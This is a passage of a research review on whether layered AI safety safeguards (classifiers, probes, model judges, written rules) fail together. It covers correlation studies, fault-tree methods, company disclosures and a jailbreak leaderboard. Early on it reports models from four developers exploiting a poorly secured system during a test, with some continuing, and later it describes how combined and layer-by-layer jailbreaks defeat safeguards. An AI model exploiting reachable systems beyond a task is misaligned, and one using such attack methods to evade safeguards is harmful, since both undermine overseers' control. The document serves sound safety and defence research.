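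When a fault affects only one company, others can still provide a comparison. If OpenAI's monitoring underrates a certain kind of alert, a competitor with different monitoring may notice similar behaviour in its own models and warn the rest. Anthropic found its first three incidents because OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to look. When several companies share a fault, they get less warning, and each may be reassured because its results resemble everyone else's.

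The Irregular incidents affected four developers because they used the same supplier. Constantin argues that four companies independently losing control of their models would raise questions about model capability, while one faulty test environment is a supplier management problem. This is persuasive as an assessment of containment, since the four announcements largely concern one failure. But the fault only gave the models an opportunity, and models from all four developers took it. That may point to a shared tendency, such as treating any reachable system as a legitimate target in an exercise.

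Irregular believes the incident reveals little about any particular model, because the site that shared the fictional company's name was poorly secured and most leading models could have exploited it. This is a reasonable point about the models' hacking ability, but it does not address their willingness to continue. That willingness varied between the Claude models, and Anthropic considers it a serious problem.

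In TechRadar's opinion article *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, the technology chief of the IT firm Advania UK argues that the industry depends on a small, overstretched group of specialist evaluators. The article gives no figure for the group's size. The incident at the UK institute shows that Irregular is not the only organisation with containment problems. Still, one contractor was testing models for at least four leading developers, often with only 48 to 72 hours for the work, so a mistake in its environments could affect several release decisions around the same time.

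Sharing an evaluator also has advantages. Irregular told OpenAI about its incident two days after Anthropic raised the problem, which would have been harder if each developer had used a different contractor. Repairing a shared environment also protects every customer. But it is dangerous to count four companies' results as independent when they come from the same tests.

Outside reviewers can similarly depend on the developer. In 2025, METR used evidence supplied by Anthropic to assess the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and found the evidence reasonably complete. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it invited outside assessors to review its methods and results instead of repeating its expensive tests. Reviewers can find a weak argument or a missing analysis this way, but if the model recognised the original tests, or the grader misread the answers,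 they start from the same misleading data. Repeating some of the tests in another environment, with another grader, costs more but gives reviewers a chance to find the error.

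## Testing whether safeguards fail together

Shared models, policies and test environments are reasons to expect joint failures. To find out how many there are, a developer has to send the same harmful requests to each safeguard and to the complete system, and record which ones get through. Two studies from 2026 did this for different kinds of safeguards, and interpreting the results was harder than collecting them in both cases.

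### The test procedure

The developer begins with a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones that resemble them. Before running any tests, it decides what counts as a failure. A classifier fails if it lets a harmful request through, and the complete system fails if a harmful answer reaches the user.

The developer then tests each safeguard alone on every harmful request. An input classifier can score the requests directly, and the developer can measure the main model's refusals by switching the classifiers off. Output classifiers are harder to test because they need harmful answers to score, and a well-trained model writes few of them. A helpful-only version of the model, like the one Anthropic used for Opus 5, can supply them. Next, the developer runs the same requests through the complete system, with the safeguards in the same order as in deployment. Some safeguards change what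 the next one receives, so Alotaibi and Ahmed treat the same components in a different order as a different system.

The developer needs each safeguard's outcome on every request, because totals don't show how many requests both safeguards miss. If safeguards A and B each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, both could miss the same 100, or they could have no misses in common.

| | B stops the request | B misses the request |
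|---|---|---|
| A stops the request | 837 | 63 |
| A misses the request | 63 | 37 |

If the failures were independent, about 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10 requests would get past both safeguards. The actual number is 37, which corresponds to a phi of 0.3.

Next, the developer removes one safeguard at a time from the complete system and repeats the test. The increase in failures shows how much that safeguard adds to the others. This can mislead when two safeguards overlap. If both catch the same 50 requests and no other safeguard does, removing either one causes no new failures, and the developer might conclude that neither is needed, even though removing both would let all 50 through.

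Developers also run harmless requests through the same configurations, since every added safeguard may block some of them. For example, *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) compared a language model with and without Jev, a filter that scores how harmful a prompt is. Without the filter, the model answered 349 of 520 prompts in one harmful collection and 178 of 200 in another. The filter stopped 517 prompts in the first collection and 181 in the second before they reached the model. But false refusals rose from 3 to 27 of 250 harmless prompts, or from 1.2% to 10.8%. The experiment recorded which stage stopped each prompt, and the filter was responsible for 24 of the 27.

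When two configurations receive the same requests, the requests on which their results differ are the most useful evidence. One safeguard that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested reduced an attack's success rate from 74% to 65%. 43 attempts succeeded only without the safeguard, and 15 succeeded only with it. If the safeguard made no difference, these 58 attempts should have split about evenly, and a split this uneven would be very unlikely.

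Researchers also have to decide whether each answer is harmful. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model as the grader, and it declined to judge 240 of 8,003 responses. A second grader classified 167 of those as harmful. Counting every declined response as safe would have understated the attack's success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards. When the first grader received the same prompt twice, its verdicts differed 4.7% of the time, so the researchers used the majority of five judgements for each response.

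One of the researchers then labelled 618 responses, most of them difficult cases, without seeing the graders' verdicts. The researcher labelled 494 as harmful, while the graders labelled 402 as harmful. A developer that relies on an automated grader may therefore underestimate every failure rate it records.

A model's answers can change between runs. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 700 prompts again to the same configurations, 6.3% of the responses were different, although the model always chose the most probable next word or word fragment. They attribute this to small differences in arithmetic that depend on how the computer groups the prompts. A single run therefore doesn't fully show how a safeguard behaves.

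### How many requests a test needs

Joint failures are much rarer than single failures, so a test that measures each safeguard's failure rate precisely may give only a rough estimate of how often they fail together. Two independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will fail together on about 10 of 1,000 requests. If a developer observes 10 joint failures, the 95% interval for the joint failure rate runs from roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. Safeguards with the same individual failure rates but a beta of 0.1 would fail together about 1.8% of the time, so the developer couldn't quite rule out that much common-cause failure.

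With ten times as many requests, the developer would expect about 100 joint failures and an interval of about 81 to 121. This calculation assumes the requests are unrelated. A set of 10,000 prompts made by rewording 200 requests contains much less information than 10,000 different requests, because a safeguard that misses one wording of a request will often miss others.

The less often safeguards fail, the larger a test must be to show whether they fail together. If two independent safeguards each fail on 1% of requests, both fail on about one request in 10,000. Only about one in ten tests of 1,000 requests would contain any joint failure, and a test without one gives only an upper limit on the joint failure rate. If the two safeguards' failures were correlated with a phi coefficient of 0.3, they would fail together about 30 times as often, but that is still only about three joint failures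 per 1,000 requests.

A developer can find more joint failures with the same number of requests by choosing difficult requests. This makes the results more useful for finding weaknesses, but the measured rate of joint failure no longer applies to ordinary use.

### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, which they first released in August 2026 and revised in November, tested seven safeguards that together make 21 pairs:

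- two filters that flag unusual text
- two activation probes, one reading the main model early in its computation and one midway
- a separate classifier with eight billion parameters
- an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse
- a component that alters the prompt several times and follows the majority of the responses

Most experiments mainly used Vicuna-7B, a small open model with weak safety training. The researchers repeated the work on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more readily. They ran an automated attack against each safeguard separately, on 100 harmful tasks, and did this three times with different random choices. They also ran it against the model with no safeguards.

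Researchers measured separately whether the same tasks get past two safeguards, whether a single prompt gets past both, and how often attacks on the complete system succeed.

When each safeguard faced its own attack, the correlations between tasks looked high, with phi ranging from 0.488 to 0.646 among the 15 pairs without the separate classifier. Someone who saw only these numbers might conclude that the safeguards share serious weaknesses.

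### The baseline problem

To interpret the correlations, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared them with correlations that no safeguard could have caused. They calculated the correlation between each pair of the three attack runs on the undefended model. The values were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, with an average of 0.620.

The attack succeeded on about 74% of tasks, so a phi of 0.62 means that two runs had the same outcome on about 85 of 100 tasks, compared with about 62 if the runs were independent. Much of this agreement arises because some tasks are harder than others, so any two safeguards tested on these tasks would show it too.

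Only five of the 15 pairs were above the baseline, and the largest excess was 0.026. That is much smaller than both the 0.094 difference between the highest and lowest baseline estimates and the median width of the correlations' 95% intervals, which was 0.343. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore found no evidence that any pair of safeguards failed together more often than two runs of the attack with no safeguard.

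This result held when human labels replaced the grader's. The baseline fell to 0.594, and none of the 15 pairs exceeded it. With a second type of attack, the baseline was 0.296, and only one pair exceeded it, by 0.030.

The baseline needs several runs. On Llama-2, the correlation between the first two runs was 0.504 and no pair of safeguards exceeded it, which would have confirmed the first result. Adding a third run lowered the average correlation between runs to 0.304, and eight pairs of safeguards exceeded that. The three pairwise estimates ranged from 0.171 to 0.504, too widely for the comparison to mean much. The attack succeeded on only about 15 of 100 tasks, so a few changed outcomes could change the correlation a lot.

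Safeguards whose failures correlate at the baseline level are still far from independent. The safeguards failed on many of the same tasks, so a developer who multiplied their failure rates would badly underestimate how often they fail together. Matching the baseline rules out only one explanation for the overlap, that particular pairs of safeguards share a weakness of their own.

This result is also to be expected for a reason that has little to do with diversity, which is that most of these safeguards barely affected the attack on Vicuna. Excluding the separate classifier, the attack succeeded 72% to 75% of the time against five of the six safeguards, about as often as with no safeguard. Attacking a model whose safeguard does nothing is the same as attacking the undefended model again, so the results should correlate with other runs at about the baseline. The experiment is therefore weak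 evidence about whether two effective safeguards would share a weakness.

The separate classifier, the one effective safeguard, let the first attack succeed on only 3% of attempts, and its correlations with the other six were between 0.014 and 0.110. Phi cannot be large when one safeguard fails 3% of the time and the other more than 70%, so these low values do not show that the failures are independent. The value of 0.110, for the classifier and one of the text filters, is about the highest that their failure rates allow, and nearly every task that got past the classifier also got past that filter. The classifier failed on only nine of 300 attempts, so it would be hard to learn much about how its failures overlap with those of any other safeguard.

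Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that their method is informative when defences are weak but not when they are strong, and they regard this as an open problem. The limitation matters because developers most need to know about shared weaknesses in the safeguards they rely on.

### When every safeguard receives the same prompt

In a deployed system, all the safeguards receive the same prompt, so the researchers also tested each safeguard on the same 800 prompts that their attacks had produced. One text filter and the early probe now had a phi of exactly 1, because neither blocked any prompts. Both passed on the main model's own answers, so they failed on the same prompts. The phi is therefore not evidence that they share all their weaknesses, as it normally would be.

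The researchers recommend also running the undefended model on the same prompts. If a safeguard's failures correlate almost perfectly with the undefended model's, the safeguard provides almost no protection. This was true of four of the seven safeguards, whose correlations ranged from 0.942 to 1.000.

Counting blocked prompts would not have reliably shown this. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway, so its failures had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the undefended model. One of the text filters blocked only 295 prompts, but many of those would have succeeded without it, so its correlation was lower, at 0.520.

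### Predictions and the complete system

Alotaibi and Ahmed next attacked the complete system. Because the separate classifier was much stronger than the other six safeguards, they also tested those six without it. On Vicuna, the attack succeeded against each of the six alone between 65% and 75% of the time. If the six failed independently, the success rate against all of them together would be the product of their individual rates, about 14%. A better prediction is 47.3%, the share of tasks on which the attack had defeated every one of the six separately. The measured success rate against the six together was 57.3%.

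The researchers attribute such gaps to interactions between the safeguards, which tests of single safeguards cannot detect. But some of the gap would probably appear without any interaction, because the attack involves chance and doesn't succeed on exactly the same tasks each time. At the baseline correlation, each run against the undefended model succeeds on 74% of tasks, but two runs both succeed on only about 67%. A prediction that requires success in several separate runs will therefore tend to be too low. For the four pairs of safeguards that the researchers attacked as small systems, the measured rates were 7 to 9 points above the predictions, which is about the size of this effect.

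The gap between predicted and actual results also changed direction between versions of the study. In the August version, the researchers predicted from tests of individual safeguards that the attack would get past all six on 19% of tasks, but it never succeeded against the assembled system. They then corrected a fault in the random choices of their attack runs and calibrated the safeguards on outside data, among other changes. In the November version, the complete system did worse than predicted in every comparison with enough failures to be informative. In both versions, testing safeguards individually was a poor substitute for testing the whole system, but the error may not always be in the same direction.

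The figures for false refusals are better evidence of interaction, because the harmless prompts were fixed and the results were identical in all three runs. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60 of 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one of them. The complete system refused 83, made up of those 60 and another 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. The added instruction and the component that alters prompts both change the main model's behavior, so the probes read the activity of a model that is already behaving differently. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts, the complete system refused all but two.

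The following results for Vicuna show what each part of the system contributed.

| Configuration | Successful attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No added safeguards | 74% | 8% |
| Separate classifier only | 3% | 26% |
| Six other safeguards | 57% | 82% |
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 83% |

Removing the classifier from the full set raised the attack success rate from 2% to 57% and hardly changed false refusals. Adding the other six safeguards to the classifier lowered the success rate by less than a percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance, and more than tripled false refusals. A developer with these results would have good reason to keep the classifier and drop most of the other safeguards, at least against this type of attack. But the second type got past the classifier 19% of the time, so a decision based on only one type could be wrong.

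None of the four pairs of safeguards stopped more attacks than the better safeguard in the pair did alone. Combining all six lowered the share of attacks that succeeded to 57%, from 65% for the best single safeguard. On Llama-2, however, 6.3% of attacks succeeded against the same six and 5.3% against the best single safeguard, so combining them brought no measurable improvement.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested small open models with single-message attacks, so their numbers shouldn't be applied to the leading companies' much larger models and better-funded safeguards. The measurement problems they found are more general, since the tasks in any test vary in difficulty.

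### Written rules and model judges

Yang studied a simpler case with no attacker. The study used 1,119 actions that an AI agent might take, of which 560 were labelled as dangerous enough to block and 379 as safe to allow. The other 180 called only for a warning and did not count towards the error rates. A set of written rules and four language-model judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, assessed every action.

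Yang analysed the data twice, once counting referrals to a human as catches and once counting them as misses. The choice reversed five conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that referred the most actions. The figures below count referrals as misses unless otherwise noted.

The judges' failures were clearly correlated with each other. The correlation (phi) was between 0.33 and 0.60 for the six pairs of judges, and all six results were statistically significant. For the four pairs that combined the rules with a judge, phi was between -0.03 and 0.05, and no result was significant. A pair of judges was equivalent to 1.22 to 1.44 independent layers, while the rules and one judge were equivalent to 1.86 to 2.09.

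Yang also measured what a new layer adds to three existing judges. Across the four possible sets of three, adding the rules caught 86 actions that the judges had missed, while adding the remaining judge caught 22. The advantage was smaller, 31 to 21, when referrals counted as catches. All four judges together missed 19 of the 560 dangerous actions, and adding the rules reduced that to two.

A safeguard can use a different mechanism and still add little. Another set of written rules missed 86% of the dangerous actions by itself and added only nine catches across the same four combinations. Because it missed so many, little can be learned from how its failures overlap with the judges'.

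These joint counts are small. The rules and the judge Claude Opus both missed seven actions, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 14, so the pair could be worth anywhere from 1.75 to 2.53 independent layers. The two kinds of pair differ clearly only when the three collections of actions are combined. Within each collection, nearly all the intervals overlap, and in one collection of 129 dangerous actions, no judge missed an action that the rules also missed.

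Yang also tried to show that the rules and judges were independent, which is harder than failing to find a correlation. Before calculating the results, Yang decided to accept them as independent if the odds ratio was reliably between 0.5 and 2. This ratio divides the odds that the rules miss an action when the judge misses it by the odds that they miss it when the judge catches it, so it equals 1 if the two are independent.

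No pair met this standard. Three of the four had too little data to meet it even if their odds ratio had been exactly 1. All four met a looser standard, a phi reliably below 0.30, but Yang rejected that standard because, in a planned check, a pair of judges that clearly failed together (odds ratio 8.5) also met it. The study detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, but a moderate one could still exist.

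When Yang repeated the tests with fixed versions of the Anthropic judges, the individual error rates changed more than the broad pattern. Claude Sonnet blocked or referred 76 of the 379 safe actions, compared with six in an older set of results recorded under the same version. Claude Opus missed 72 dangerous actions instead of 48. Pairs of judges were worth 1.20 to 1.37 independent layers, and the rules combined with one judge were worth 1.88 to 2.18, both much as before.

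The test material may have made the task easier than it would be in practice. For the field that the rules didn't target, Yang's data came from 224 actions labelled by both a language model and an independent person. It excludes the 31 on which they disagreed, so it contains few borderline cases. The study also tested only one mechanism, other than language models, that was good enough to be informative. It is unknown whether a specially trained classifier would resemble the rules or the judges.

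### What a correlation says about a shared weakness

If two safeguards fail together at a rate higher than the product of their individual failure rates, the developer can't treat them as independent, whatever the cause. This rules out a safety claim based on multiplying the rates. Concluding that the safeguards share a particular weakness takes more evidence, because the same correlation can come from hard tasks, an ineffective safeguard, or a grader that makes the same mistake about both.

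A low correlation may mean that the safeguards fail on different requests, but it can also occur because one safeguard almost never fails, their failure rates differ greatly, or the test found too few joint failures. It also applies only to the inputs tested. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) found that a layered system that had stopped every attempt at a standard attack failed on 71% of requests when they attacked its layers in turn.

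The two measurement studies differ on whether correlations can help a developer choose safeguards. Yang recommends using them to pick promising combinations and then testing the complete system. He cites the August version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's work for the same advice. Alotaibi and Ahmed are more doubtful in the November version. Their correlations were too close together and too uncertain to show which safeguards were near-substitutes.

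Both positions are reasonable given their data. Yang compared two very different kinds of layer and found a large difference in correlation, from about zero to a median of 0.43. A difference that large can guide a choice between adding rules and adding another judge. Neither study supports ranking pairs of similar safeguards by correlation differences of a few hundredths. Both conclude that the developer must test the complete system.

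To find out why two safeguards fail together, a developer can look for the suspected cause in the requests that both missed. Yang tried this with actions whose text disguised a command, because such disguises might fool several judges at once. Two judges missed these actions together less often than they missed other actions together. But no pair of judges both missed more than three actions in the most heavily disguised group, so the result rules out only a strong effect.

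A more direct test is to change the suspected cause. Alotaibi and Ahmed expected the safeguards to fail together because they all surrounded the same main model. Their experiment could not test this explanation because it never changed the model while keeping the safeguards the same. They suggest strengthening the main model's safety training without changing the safeguards. If the shared model causes the remaining correlation, the correlation should fall. Similarly, if two classifiers were trained on the same dataset, a developer could retrain one on different data and send both the original requests again. If the retrained classifier misses about as many requests as before, but the other classifier misses fewer of those same requests, the shared data was probably part of the cause.

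## How developers review their own safety measures

A joint test counts the requests that get past every layer, but developers can run it only after they have chosen the base models, gathered the data and built the classifiers. A design review can start earlier. In a review, engineers examine how each layer works, list what the layers have in common, and decide which shared causes of failure to remove and which to test. Aircraft and car makers have done this for decades, and AI developers could apply most of the same methods to records they already keep.

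### Fault trees and failure modes

Fault tree analysis starts with the harm and works backwards to its causes. Engineers put the unwanted event at the top, for example a harmful answer about biological weapons reaching a user, and connect it to the events that would bring it about. An OR gate joins events of which any one is enough, and an AND gate joins events that must all happen. Suppose a developer relies on the model's refusals, an input classifier and an output classifier. Harm gets through only if all three fail:

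harm = R AND I AND O

Each failure then gets its own branch. The input classifier might miss a request because of a flaw of its own, i, or because the request falls into a gap, G, in training data that all three layers share. If the refusals and the output classifier can also fail because of their own flaws, r and o, or because of the shared gap, the tree simplifies to

harm = G OR (r AND i AND o)

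A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of events that is enough to cause the harm. This tree has two, one with three events and one with only G, the shared gap. The gap is therefore a single point of failure, even though the developer has three layers.

If each of three layers misses 10% of harmful requests and the failures are independent, 0.1% of those requests get past all three. If 1% of harmful requests fall into a gap that all three share, and each layer still misses 10% overall, about 1.07% get past all three, nearly eleven times as many. An analyst who diagrams the three failures without tracing their causes will multiply their rates and get 0.1%.

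Failure modes and effects analysis works in the other direction, from the parts to the harm. For each component, engineers list the ways it can fail, the cause and effect of each failure, and how someone would notice it. Many teams also score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores to rank the failures. For example, an input classifier might miss harmful requests in a rarely used language because its training data included few examples in that language.

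Analysts usually consider one failure at a time and assume that everything else works, which hides joint failures. They may rate a miss by the input classifier as minor because the output classifier should catch the answer, and a miss by the output classifier as minor because the input classifier should have stopped the request. The analysis is more useful if they also compare the causes listed for different components. If "few training examples in this language" is listed for both classifiers, both could fail on the same exchange, so neither miss is minor.

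### Dependent-failure reviews in aircraft and cars

Aviation engineers check for shared causes as a separate step. ARP4761, a guideline for civil aircraft from the standards body SAE International, divides this step into three analyses. In a zonal analysis, engineers check each area of the aircraft for equipment that could damage its neighbours. In a particular risks analysis, they follow one event, such as a bird strike or a burst engine, through every system it could affect. In a common mode analysis, they return to the fault tree and check whether the events under each AND gate are independent, using a checklist of possible shared causes such as the same software, specification, manufacturing process or maintenance error. If they find a shared cause, they must justify accepting it or change the design.

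ISO 26262, the international standard for electrical and electronic systems in cars, calls for a dependent failure analysis. This analysis covers common-cause failures and cascading failures, in which the failure of one part makes another fail. Two components count as independent only if neither kind of failure could defeat the safety requirement. Manufacturers have a practical reason to show independence, because the standard lets them divide a strict requirement between two sufficiently independent components and build each to a less demanding level. American nuclear regulators also require an assessment of common-cause failure in digital safety systems.

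The types of dependence that car engineers look for have close counterparts in AI systems:

- shared resources, such as one software service that runs several classifiers
- shared information, such as a user's own account of what a request is for
- components of the same type, such as two classifiers with the same base model
- shared development methods, such as one training process for every safeguard

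Cascading failures occur too. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, safeguards that changed the main model's behaviour also changed the activity that the probes read.

The methods transfer less well when engineers need numerical estimates. A valve has a small number of known failure modes and often a long service record, but nobody can list all the ways a language model might misread a request. Engineers therefore still have to get these estimates from joint tests.

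### A worked example

The table below describes a hypothetical developer with six safety measures. A named entry means at least two measures share that item, and a dash means the measure has its own or doesn't need one. "Large" is the company's main model, and "small" is the model it used to make both classifiers. The synthetic data consists of example requests that the large model wrote.

| Safety measure | Base model | Data source | Written policy | Grader | Test set | Software service | Team |
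|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Large | Synthetic | Main | AI judge | Standard | Chat | – |
| Input classifier | Small | Synthetic | Main | AI judge | Standard | Screening | Safeguards |
| Output classifier | Small | Synthetic | Main | AI judge | Standard | Screening | Safeguards |
| Activation probe | Large | Synthetic | Main | AI judge | Standard | Chat | Safeguards |
| Account monitoring | – | – | Main | – | – | – | – |
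| Pre-release evaluation | Large | Synthetic | Main | AI judge | Standard | – | – |
| Most measures sharing one item | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

To find the worst shared cause, reviewers can start by counting the measures that each cause affects, but they also need to consider which measures it would defeat, whether anyone would notice and how hard it would be to fix. An outage of the screening service would stop both classifiers, but engineers would notice at once, and the company can block messages until the service returns. All six measures use the same written policy, so a gap in it could defeat them all, but outside experts can read the policy in a day and compare it with a list of known harms. The company also has a good reason to keep one policy, since its measures would otherwise contradict one another.

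The synthetic data is probably the worst shared cause in this example. If the large model rarely writes about some kind of harm, all four layers that could stop a request have had little training on it. The pre-release evaluation uses requests from the same source, so it would miss the gap. Only account monitoring would remain, and it usually acts after the user has received an answer. A person reading hundreds of thousands of examples is unlikely to notice what is missing.

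The developer next tests the safety measures with requests from another source. Suppose specialists who haven't seen the synthetic data write 500 harmful requests, and the developer runs them through each of the four layers separately and then through the complete system. On the standard test, 4 of 2,000 requests (0.2%) got past all four layers. On the new test, 20 of 500 (4%) do, and most of those concern diseases of crops and livestock. The developer now has evidence that the layers share a gap and knows roughly where it is.

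The developer could add examples on crops and livestock to the training of every layer, which would close this gap but leave others that nobody has found. A better redesign would also retrain the output classifier on a separate collection, written by specialists and drawn from past misuse, while the other layers keep the synthetic data. If all four layers were trained on the whole new collection, it would become their next shared source. The developer would also have to keep some of the specialists' requests out of training to test whether the change had worked. The redesign would mainly take up the specialists' time, since they write examples much more slowly than a model does.

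The table can miss shared dependencies. It counts the two base models as different, although they may have been trained on much the same web text. The reviewers also chose the columns, so the table may leave out a dependence that none of them thought of.

### What developers publish about their layers

Whether safety layers fail together became more important in 2025, when companies began to rely on those layers more openly. Until then, leading developers had argued that their models lacked dangerous biological abilities. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an analysis of their claims that year, describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI came to accept that their most powerful models might have such abilities. The companies then argued that classifiers would block harmful answers and that security measures would keep extremists from stealing the models.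 OpenAI has since placed its Astra model at its highest level of cyber risk, and the company's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model's ability to find unknown software flaws calls for stronger safeguards.

The four companies disclosed very different amounts of evidence in 2025. According to the same analysis, Anthropic and OpenAI published reasonable outlines of their safeguards and decent evidence that they were robust, although neither published a complete safety case. Google DeepMind used classifiers, but its report had almost no information about them and did not specify that they blocked harmful answers. xAI announced "filters" without explaining what they were or how well they worked. It reported that even without the filters, its model answered none of the harmful requests by default and 1% under a jailbreak. The analysis calls xAI's claims dubious because the model did not refuse direct requests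 about making a nerve agent.

xAI's figure concerns one layer tested alone. Developers also test their layers together, according to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members in 2025 included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its review of members' practice explains that separate tests help find the weaknesses of a particular component, while combined tests can reveal problems among components that work correctly alone. It warns that internal testers may have blind spots because of their organisation's biases, the kind of shared cause that the "team" column is meant to record.

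The Forum describes analysis of the system's design as "not yet common practice". It suggests System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which engineers look for hazards that arise from how components interact, even when no component has failed. Some members had begun to estimate the risk that remains after all safeguards, accounting for how well the safeguards work together. These descriptions cover the industry in general and don't identify which companies follow which practices.

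OpenAI has said it aims to decorrelate its biology safeguards, which would make them less likely to fail together. Anthropic's review of its cyber incidents recorded which safeguards would have caught each incident, so readers can see where two safeguards would have caught the same one. This is the right kind of record for studying joint failure, but it covers only three incidents.

Published results are hard to compare across companies. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, finds that most companies report test results either before or after adding safeguards, but not both. Reporting both would show how much the safeguards achieve together, but showing how much the layers overlap would also require results for each one. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether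 safeguards work or how they compare across models. UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* offers a step-by-step plan for such evaluations, based on five principles.

Companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out how they intend to identify and manage severe risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve of these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

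Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do, and gave credit for having a commitment without judging its quality. A low grade therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a company's safeguards are weak. The results are more informative about who checks the work. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was also zero. If the team that builds the safeguards also decides whether they're independent of each other, an omission in its reasoning may go unchallenged.

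The frameworks can also make different companies' protections weaken together. In 2025, the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed weaker safeguards if other developers did not adopt similar ones, although OpenAI promised to stay more protective than those developers. If one company released a poorly protected model, the others could therefore have a reason to lower their standards.

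### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI published a comparison of four companies' safeguards under the same attacks. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 attack techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them automatically. Of the more than 100 million possible combinations, they tested 1,000 assembled at random and 500 chosen by an experienced tester.

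The researchers used 360 harmful requests, divided equally among five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Outside specialists reviewed half of the requests to check that they had little legitimate use. The researchers first tried each attack on a small sample of requests, and tested only those that did well on the full set. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

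| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

The costs are based on an attacker who has FAR.AI's own tools, and the organisation's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), presents them as a measure of difficulty, not a market price. The expert's attacks worked far more often than the random ones. On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6% of the random attacks. The expert's attacks did best in the areas where random attacks had succeeded, so Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise mostly made attacks on existing weaknesses more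 effective and did not uncover new kinds of weakness.

Newer models weren't always safer. The expert attacks included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in the other four areas. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the older models from Anthropic and OpenAI, had none in any area.

The grading probably made every model look somewhat safer than it was. Three automated evaluators scored each answer, and an attack counted as successful only if all three agreed that it was. On 600 answers that people had also labelled, the evaluators wrongly reported success in 2.3% of the failed attacks but missed 23.6% of the successful ones. Requiring agreement helps explain the difference, because a single evaluator's mistake was enough to miss a successful attack, while all three had to be wrong to count a failed one as successful.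 The three evaluators used the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, so they may well have made some of the same mistakes.

In biology, the evaluators missed 33% of successful attacks. If they missed the same share for every jailbreak, even one that always worked would score only 67%, below the required 75%. The misses were not spread that evenly, since ten biological jailbreaks were found on Grok 4.3. Still, although no universal jailbreaks in biology were found on Grok 4.5, the evaluators may have missed some.

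Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random attacks also doesn't rule out that many exist. Up to about 0.3% of all combinations could still be universal, by the usual 95% limit for a result of zero. With more than 100 million combinations, that could be some 300,000 universal jailbreaks, if the sample is representative. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which they consider to require more resources but to be particularly effective against the best-protected systems. The layered system that McKenzie and colleagues tested withstood a standard attack but not one that targeted its layers in turn.

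With the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires developers to use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks reliably gets practical help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues don't claim that meeting the standard makes a model secure, but they consider failure informative because other companies already use publicly described defences that stop these attacks. The standard doesn't require a particular number of layers, although they recommend several, with input and output filters that are independent of each other. They compare this to an aircraft that can still land after one engine fails.

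*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* credits the strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defences. That is plausible, but the test can't confirm it. Timm and colleagues sent requests through each company's API and scored the final answers, which don't show how many layers would have stopped a request.

Suppose one system has two independent layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests, and another has one layer that misses 1% and a second that misses everything. Both systems let through 1%, so they would get the same score. But if an attacker found a way past one layer of the first system and the working layer of the second, the first would still stop 90% of harmful requests and the second would stop none. Grok's low score is also ambiguous, because its layers may have shared a weakness or there may have been too few of them. Each company could distinguish these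 cases by repeating FAR.AI's attacks with one layer switched off at a time, which an outside tester can't do without the company's help.

The results also apply only to the interface the researchers used. Companies may run different safety layers in their other products, as OpenAI does with its monitor for Astra's actions.

### How a safety case would handle independence

A developer that has reviewed its design and measured joint failures still has to explain why the results justify a release. It can do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The main claim rests on smaller claims, which rest on evidence. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) used a method called Assurance 2.0 to study how much confidence such an argument can support.

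Barrett and colleagues give the example of a company that promises to detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. Monitoring must detect the attack within one day, staff must revise the safety case within the next five, and the company must then shut the model down within one. These claims and the assumptions behind them form an argument with seven parts. When Barrett and colleagues gave the parts illustrative probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9 and multiplied them, confidence in the overall promise was 17%. For 95% confidence, each part would need a probability of about 99.3%.

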